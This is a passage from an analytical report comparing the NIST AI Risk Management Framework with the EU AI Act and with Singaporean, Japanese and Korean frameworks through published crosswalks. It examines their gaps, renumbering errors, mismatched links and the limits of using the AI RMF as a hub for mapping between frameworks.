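NIST's table gives companies no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because no EU body has approved it and the Act gives it no role. A company can show it to a regulator only as a reading aid. Even official EU documents may not give this presumption. The Commission has presented its code of practice for general-purpose AI as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) points out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

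The standards are late. According to the same research note, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. They also missed an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development in October.

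EN 18286 would help the recruitment company organize its compliance work, including the quality management system that Article 17 requires. It would not show that the company's training data is suitable or that the tool treats older applicants fairly. The company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not fill that gap, because the Commission has not cited that standard for the Act.

The ISO and EU standards are kept apart for a substantive reason. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, analyzed the ISO/IEC work in 2023 and 2024 and found that it did not fully fit the Act. One problem was that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 treat risk largely in terms of an organization's objectives, while the Act is concerned with risks to individuals. Risk tolerance and acceptable residual risk differ in much the same way, which suggests that mapping the AI RMF to the Act through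 an ISO crosswalk would not solve the problem.

Harmonised standards also have problems, including how open the process is. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards. This scrutiny matters more for a standard with legal effect than for a voluntary table.

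### Is a shared vocabulary still useful?

On 1 December 2022, the US and the EU agreed on a joint roadmap for trustworthy AI and risk management, and NIST published its table eight weeks later. The roadmap's main aims included shared terminology and cooperation on international standards and on tracking AI risks. It was meant to let the two sides keep different legal systems but still understand each other's technical work. NIST also described alignment with international standards as a top priority for the AI RMF.

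Agreeing on shared terms is a sensible aim. If an engineer in Texas writes "robustness" in a test report, a lawyer in Brussels needs to know whether it includes resistance to deliberate attacks. Without an agreed meaning, they might not notice that they mean different things. Common terms also make it easier to reuse test methods, which can be the expensive part of compliance, even when the pass mark differs.

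NIST adapted the AI RMF's definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text. The OECD updated its wording in 2023, and the EU Act's definition closely follows the update. The definitions are not identical, but they share a source, so a reader can compare them phrase by phrase and trace how they diverged. NIST's table has no row for the definition, although it is probably a better link between the documents than several that do appear.

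The roadmap also led to a joint list of 65 AI terms with definitions, which the two sides published in May 2023 and expanded in April 2024. Neither a glossary nor a table of matching words establishes that two duties are equivalent, but a glossary is more useful because it lets a reader see whether two people using a word mean the same thing. A crosswalk that lists only the words can give a false impression of agreement, particularly for "fair" and "safe", which everyone supports in general.

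### Changes to the American vocabulary

US policy has since moved away from some of these shared terms. The 2025 AI Action Plan's instruction to remove certain topics from the AI RMF mentions equity but none of the seven characteristics by name. It could still affect the fairness row, because the AI RMF explains fairness partly in terms of "equality and equity". If NIST deletes the reference to equity but keeps the heading, the row will look unchanged even though fairness will have a narrower meaning in the AI RMF.

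The instruction also makes the AI RMF differ from the OECD principles. The OECD added a reference to misinformation in 2024, and a year later the White House told NIST to remove the topic from the framework. A new crosswalk would need to show this difference, and a list of shared terms is poorly suited to that.

NIST has not finished the revision, but it has posted a concept note for a new profile that adapts the framework to critical infrastructure.

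The order of 29 September 2026 to write "SI" instead of "AI" goes further, since it changes the name of the technology. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes the order's policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. The State Department had already told US diplomats to make the change in their documents and negotiating positions. They may now have to discuss "SI" with counterparts whose laws and principles use the term "AI".

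NIST has begun to comply. A bulletin of 9 November (NIST, 2026) announced a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning systems. The draft's abstract, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), uses "SI systems" throughout, but the keywords still include "artificial intelligence". That keyword makes the draft easier to find, but the mix of terms is a small sign of the confusion to come. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), a notice about a guide to technology risk, lists "super intelligence" with cybersecurity and privacy.

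Because of the new name, someone matching terms by searching for "AI system" would miss relevant passages in new NIST documents. A European reader who does find "super intelligence" might take it in its usual sense, a system far more capable than any human, and conclude that the document does not apply to a tool for sorting job applications.

Dickey explains that under the order, "super intelligence" currently covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. A mapper can therefore treat "SI" in a new NIST document as the old "AI" for now. The order does not affect the EU's definitions or the recruitment company's duties.

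The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to the existing statutes. If Congress defined the term more narrowly than AI is defined now, the two terms would no longer be interchangeable, and mappers would have to check which meaning was used in each US document.

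## Crosswalks with Singapore, Japan and Korea

Governments were directly involved in the crosswalks with Singapore, Japan and Korea. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, and Japan's AI Safety Institute each worked with NIST. Korea's TTA wrote its crosswalk in consultation with NIST and with support from the Korean science ministry. The three countries and the United States all signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024, along with six other countries and the EU. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (2025), a United Nations University report, treats the declaration as a sign of commitment to interoperable AI governance.

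### Three grades of interoperability

The parties describe their aims differently, and Singapore's are the most ambitious. The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains Singapore's testing framework, says the 2025 crosswalk will make it easier for businesses to meet "their AI safety obligations in both countries". Korea's TTA wants to help users manage AI risks "from two perspectives". The Japanese documents are meant only to compare terms and concepts.

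These aims involve three grades of interoperability:

- **Shared vocabulary:** people who use one framework can tell what the other means by a term.
- **Reusable evidence:** a company can use a record or test result from one framework to help show that it has done something under the other.
- **Formal recognition:** the body behind one framework accepts work under the other in place of its own checks.

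| Crosswalk | What it links | Grade it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2023 | 19 AI RMF categories to testing processes | Reusable evidence, but only roughly |
| Singapore, 2025 | 212 suggested actions to testing processes | Reusable evidence |
| Japan, first document | Definitions | Shared vocabulary, with gaps |
| Japan, second document | 39 topics | Shared vocabulary |
| Korea, 2024 | 67 checklist items and 72 AI RMF subcategories | Reusable evidence, for part of the AI RMF |

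None of the five crosswalks includes an agreement to formally recognize another country's certificates or test results. There is currently little to recognize, because the AI RMF and Singapore's framework are both voluntary and neither has a pass mark. However, Korea's TTA runs a certification program for trustworthy AI, and Singapore has begun to accredit companies that test AI systems. A US body could in principle accept a Korean certificate or a report from an accredited Singaporean tester.

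### Singapore's AI Verify and the 2023 table

AI Verify is a framework and a set of software tools that companies use to assess their own AI systems. IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission launched it in May 2022. It has 11 principles, such as transparency, safety and fairness. Each principle has outcomes, processes for reaching them, and the evidence a company should keep. For every process, the company marks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

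This structure helps companies reuse evidence. For example, process 5.1.1 covers training staff in the security risks of AI, and the *AI Verify Testing Framework* suggests training and attendance records as evidence. The same records would help with Govern 2.2, the AI RMF subcategory on training, but they would cover only security and might not include the company's partners.

NIST's crosswalk (2023) lists AI Verify processes for all 19 AI RMF categories but not for the 72 subcategories, so a company has to work out which part of a category each process supports.

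The table also leaves out AI Verify's software tests. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, says in *Explaining the Crosswalk* that this is because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to map them to. But FPF also points out that the test results can support AI RMF outcomes. For Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, NIST suggests comparing a system's performance across groups, and AI Verify's fairness test does this. A company that relied on the table alone could overlook this evidence.

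Some of the links are too broad to be much use. Six categories cite Transparency 1.2.4 by number, and five more cite a range that includes it. FPF's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements* (2024), which spells out what each number refers to, describes it as consulting end users "at the earliest stages of AI system development". One of the six categories is Manage 4, which covers responding to and recovering from risks and monitoring the plans for doing so. Early consultation may help a little with that, but it would be weak evidence that a company can recover from an incident.

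IMDA and NIST linked six AI RMF categories to a section called "Organisational Considerations". FPF marks that section as "In development", so companies could not yet look up its processes.

### The 2025 table for generative AI

The original AI Verify was built for systems that classify things or predict numbers. IMDA extended it to generative AI in May 2025 and released a second crosswalk, which NIST (2025) also hosts. It links AI Verify to NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI RMF that suggests specific actions under many of the framework's subcategories.

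It is much more detailed than the 2023 table. It lists at least one AI Verify process beside each of its 212 actions, and exactly one beside about three quarters of them. Safety 4.1.1, a process for testing generative AI, appears beside nine actions. It involves running benchmarks and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

A few processes do a lot of the work, however:

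- Accountability 9.10.1 appears beside 19 actions.
- Safety 4.9.1 appears beside 16.
- Accountability 9.5.4 appears beside 15.

No action has more than one of these three, so together they cover 50 actions, or almost a quarter of the table.

Safety 4.9.1, for example, covers content provenance, meaning where a piece of digital content came from and how it has changed. This single process includes identifying harms such as deepfakes, collecting feedback on labels, choosing methods to trace content, monitoring content in real time, keeping records of changes, and working with third parties. A company that has done half of this might reasonably mark "Yes" and explain the rest. Someone using the crosswalk would then find the same "Yes" beside all 16 NIST actions and have to read the explanation and the underlying records to learn which ones the company had carried out.

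NIST splits some topics into many small actions that AI Verify groups together, so the repetition is not necessarily a mistake. However, it makes the table work better from NIST to Singapore than the other way. A company that has carried out all 16 actions has probably done most of Safety 4.9.1, but a tick beside Safety 4.9.1 is weak evidence that a company has carried out any particular action.

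### What the renumbering did to the 2023 links

IMDA's 2025 update also renumbered many processes. The 2023 crosswalk gives only process numbers and the names of principles, so some of its references now point to the wrong process or to none.

| 2023 reference | What it meant | Number since 2025 | What the old number leads to now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.2.4 | Consulting end users early | 1.1.5 | Nothing |
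| Explainability 2.1 | Preferring models that can explain their decisions | 2.2 | A software test of what drives the model's output |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | Checking a vendor's accuracy claims | 3.12 | Nothing |
| Safety 4.1.1 | Assessing how seriously the system could affect people | 4.2.1 | Benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI |
| Safety 4.6 | Identifying the risk that remains after mitigation | 4.7 | Planning for backup systems |

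Readers who look up a missing number can at least tell that something is wrong. The safety links are more likely to mislead them because the old numbers still exist and lead to plausible processes. A company that looks up Safety 4.1.1 for Govern 1 will find red-teaming, which sounds relevant to AI risk, and may never realize that the crosswalk referred to an impact assessment.

Some links still match the current framework, including Security 5.1 on staff competence. But the six links to "Organisational Considerations" no longer have a target, because the current framework has no section 12. NIST's list marks the first ISO/IEC 23894 crosswalk as superseded but has no such warning for this one. The easiest way to update a link is to look up the old wording in FPF's annex and search for it in the new framework.

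In the update, IMDA also copied some of the AI RMF's text into AI Verify, though neither crosswalk shows this. Outcome 4.10, on scientific integrity and testing, is almost word for word the AI RMF's Map 2.3. Process 4.7.1 contains the text of Measure 3.2, on risks that are hard to measure. Companies therefore don't have to work out whether differently worded clauses mean the same thing in these passages. But NIST is revising the AI RMF, so the passages may no longer match after the revision.

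### Japan's two documents disagree

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are voluntary guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. *Crosswalk 1* (April 2024) compares the guidelines' definitions with those of the AI RMF. *Crosswalk 2* (September 2024) compares the two documents on 39 topics.

The first crosswalk finds no definition of validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy in the Japanese guidelines, and "no clear mention of resilience". It also shows that the guidelines and the AI RMF use some of the same terms with different meanings. In the AI RMF, accuracy is how close results are to the true values. In the Japanese guidelines, an accurate system "works satisfactorily for the requirements". If a customer requires a system to read 80% of handwritten forms correctly and it reads 85%, the system is accurate in the Japanese sense. In the AI RMF's sense, 85% is a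 measurement, and someone still has to decide whether it is good enough.

The second document gives a much smoother picture. For 33 of the 39 topics, its only comment is "No differences noted".

| Topic | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability and interpretability | No Japanese definition of either | No differences noted |
| Privacy | No Japanese definition | No differences noted |
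| Security and resilience | Security defined; no clear mention of resilience | No differences noted |
| Validity and reliability | No definition of validation; accuracy defined differently | No differences noted |

A footnote partly explains the contrast by defining the phrase to mean that the comparison found no *major conceptual* differences, and "it does not imply that no differences are present". This is a reasonable explanation for explainability, because the Japanese guidelines call for companies to work out what kind of explanation people need and provide it. They can therefore share the AI RMF's general idea without defining the word.

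In the AI RMF, a resilient system can withstand unexpected events and, if necessary, fail safely and gracefully. If the Japanese guidelines don't clearly mention this, the concept itself, not just the term, is missing or at least hard to find. A company that has followed the guidelines should not assume that it has covered resilience.

The reference in that row also looks wrong. It cites Part 2.C.8 of the guidelines, but the first document lists security as principle 5, and principle 8 appears to cover education and literacy. The row on staff training does not cite principle 8, though it would fit there.

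The six topics with comments are more useful. On decommissioning, for example, the AI RMF emphasizes shutting a system down safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what to tell stakeholders once it is no longer in use. A company with customers in both countries can plan for both. But the table is inconsistent on this topic, because its "Governance" row covers all 19 Govern subcategories, including the one on decommissioning, and lists no differences.

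Both crosswalks use the guidelines of April 2024. In a January 2025 overview, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) scheduled an update for that March, so the 2024 edition is probably no longer current. The second document's long lists of section numbers are worth checking against the latest edition before use.

### Korea's table works in both directions

TTA's *Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI* is a checklist of 67 questions for developers, such as whether they have a defense against attempts to copy their model. The crosswalk TTA wrote, which NIST (2024) hosts, is the only one of the five with a table for each direction, one starting from the Korean items and the other from the AI RMF subcategories.

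Only four of the 67 Korean items have no AI RMF counterpart. They cover plotting training data to spot errors, collecting data with different kinds of devices, checking whether developers removed too many features from the data, and looking for bias in the user interface. The last gap is surprising because TTA links the item just before it, on bias in source code, to the AI RMF's subcategory on fairness and bias, which is broad enough for both.

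In the other direction, 19 of the 72 subcategories have no Korean counterpart. Many are about decisions at the level of the organization:

- how much risk it will tolerate
- what AI systems it has
- how a system serves its mission and business
- whether development or deployment should go ahead
- how it retires a system

The guidebook also has no counterpart for the AI RMF's subcategory on environmental impact. These gaps make sense for a guide aimed at people building a product.

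The headline of a TTA news item listed by the Korea AI Safety Institute mentions "close alignment" between the two frameworks. That is fair for a company moving from the guidebook to the AI RMF, since 94% of the guidebook's items have a counterpart there. But those items match only 74% of the AI RMF's subcategories, so a company that finished the whole guidebook would still have to start from scratch on the rest.

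#### What the asterisks mean

TTA put an asterisk on four links where the Korean item covers only part of a broader subcategory. One Korean item calls for a process to report ethical problems such as discrimination. TTA links it to Govern 5.2, which covers feeding all kinds of feedback into a system's design. The link appears in the table that starts from the Korean items but not in the one that starts from the AI RMF, where readers might have taken it to mean that a reporting process is enough for Govern 5.2.

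This is a good way to show that a link works better in one direction, and it supplies some of the information about relation types that most crosswalks lack. Unfortunately, TTA used it sparingly. Apart from those four links, the second table exactly reverses the first. For example, item 04-1d, on training the people who label data, has no asterisk beside Govern 2.2, although that subcategory covers the organization's personnel and partners in general.

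Some other links look like mistakes. TTA maps two items on "protected attributes" to the AI RMF's subcategory on privacy. But in work on fairness, protected attributes are traits such as sex or age that should not lead to discrimination, and one of the two items is in the guidebook's section on removing bias. The mapper may have taken "protected" to refer to privacy.

### Can the AI RMF serve as a hub?

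If every framework has a crosswalk to the AI RMF, a company might use the AI RMF to map between any two of them. Connecting ten frameworks this way takes ten crosswalks, instead of the 45 needed to connect each pair directly.

The Korean crosswalk and Microsoft's table for ISO/IEC 42001, also on NIST's site, make it possible to test the idea.

| Korean item | AI RMF subcategory | ISO/IEC 42001 | Result |
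|---|---|---|---|
| 14-1b: logs for tracking the system's decisions | Measure 2.4: monitoring in production | Includes B.6.2.8, recording of event logs | Works well |
| 04-1d: training and instructions for data labelers | Govern 2.2: training in AI risk management | 7.2, competence | Works for that group of workers |
| 07-2a: open-source license compliance | Govern 6.1: third-party risks, including intellectual property | B.10.2, allocating responsibilities; B.10.3, suppliers | Doubtful |
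| 14-1c: user logs for monitoring user experience | Govern 6.1 | B.10.2 and B.10.3 | Fails |

The first link in the chain from user logs is wrong because it matches collecting logs to monitor users' experience with third-party risk. The two have little to do with each other, so the company ends up at a clause on suppliers. Manage 4.1 would have been a better match, since it includes capturing and evaluating input from users after deployment. TTA lists that subcategory as having no Korean equivalent, so the bad link seems to have created a false gap too.

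The open-source example is a bigger problem for the hub idea, because both of its links are defensible. License compliance belongs under Govern 6.1 because the subcategory mentions intellectual property, and suppliers belong there because they are third parties. But a developer who downloads a free library may have no supplier to deal with, so the two clauses may not overlap with each other, even though each overlaps with a different part of Govern 6.1.

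Unlike overlap, containment carries across two links. If everything in clause A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. A chain through the AI RMF would therefore be reliable if each link were marked as a subset and they all ran in the same direction. TTA marks four links as subsets, and Microsoft marks none.

Singapore is another test case because it also has a direct table, *ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify* (2024). The 2023 crosswalk places AI Verify's processes on data quality under Govern 6, the category on third parties. Microsoft's table then leads from Govern 6 to suppliers again. The direct table matches the same processes with ISO's controls on data, which is clearly a better fit.

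The direct table, however, covers only the controls in Annex A of the ISO standard and leaves out the main clauses, including 7.2 on competence. Mapping through the AI RMF connects that clause to AI Verify's process on staff competence in security. Using a shared framework can therefore turn up possible matches that a direct table misses, but someone has to compare the clauses at both ends before relying on them.

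### Has anyone saved money?

ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reported that the 2023 crosswalk was meant to reduce the cost of meeting multiple requirements. FPF writes that the crosswalk's practical relevance for organizations active in both countries "cannot be overstated".

Neither gives an example of a company that used the crosswalk or an estimate of how much work a crosswalk might save, and nor do the announcements and crosswalks from Singapore, Japan and Korea. The evidence of interest in AI Verify itself is better. According to the AI Verify Foundation, companies including Google, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines were consulted while AI Verify was being developed, and more than 30 organizations later took part in a pilot for testing generative AI applications. But consulting on a framework or testing an application doesn't require a crosswalk, so this isn't evidence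 either way about whether crosswalks save work.

A crosswalk could plausibly save a company some time, since it can use the same training records for both frameworks. Measuring the saving would require comparing the hours companies spend on a second framework with and without the crosswalk, including the time spent checking its links.
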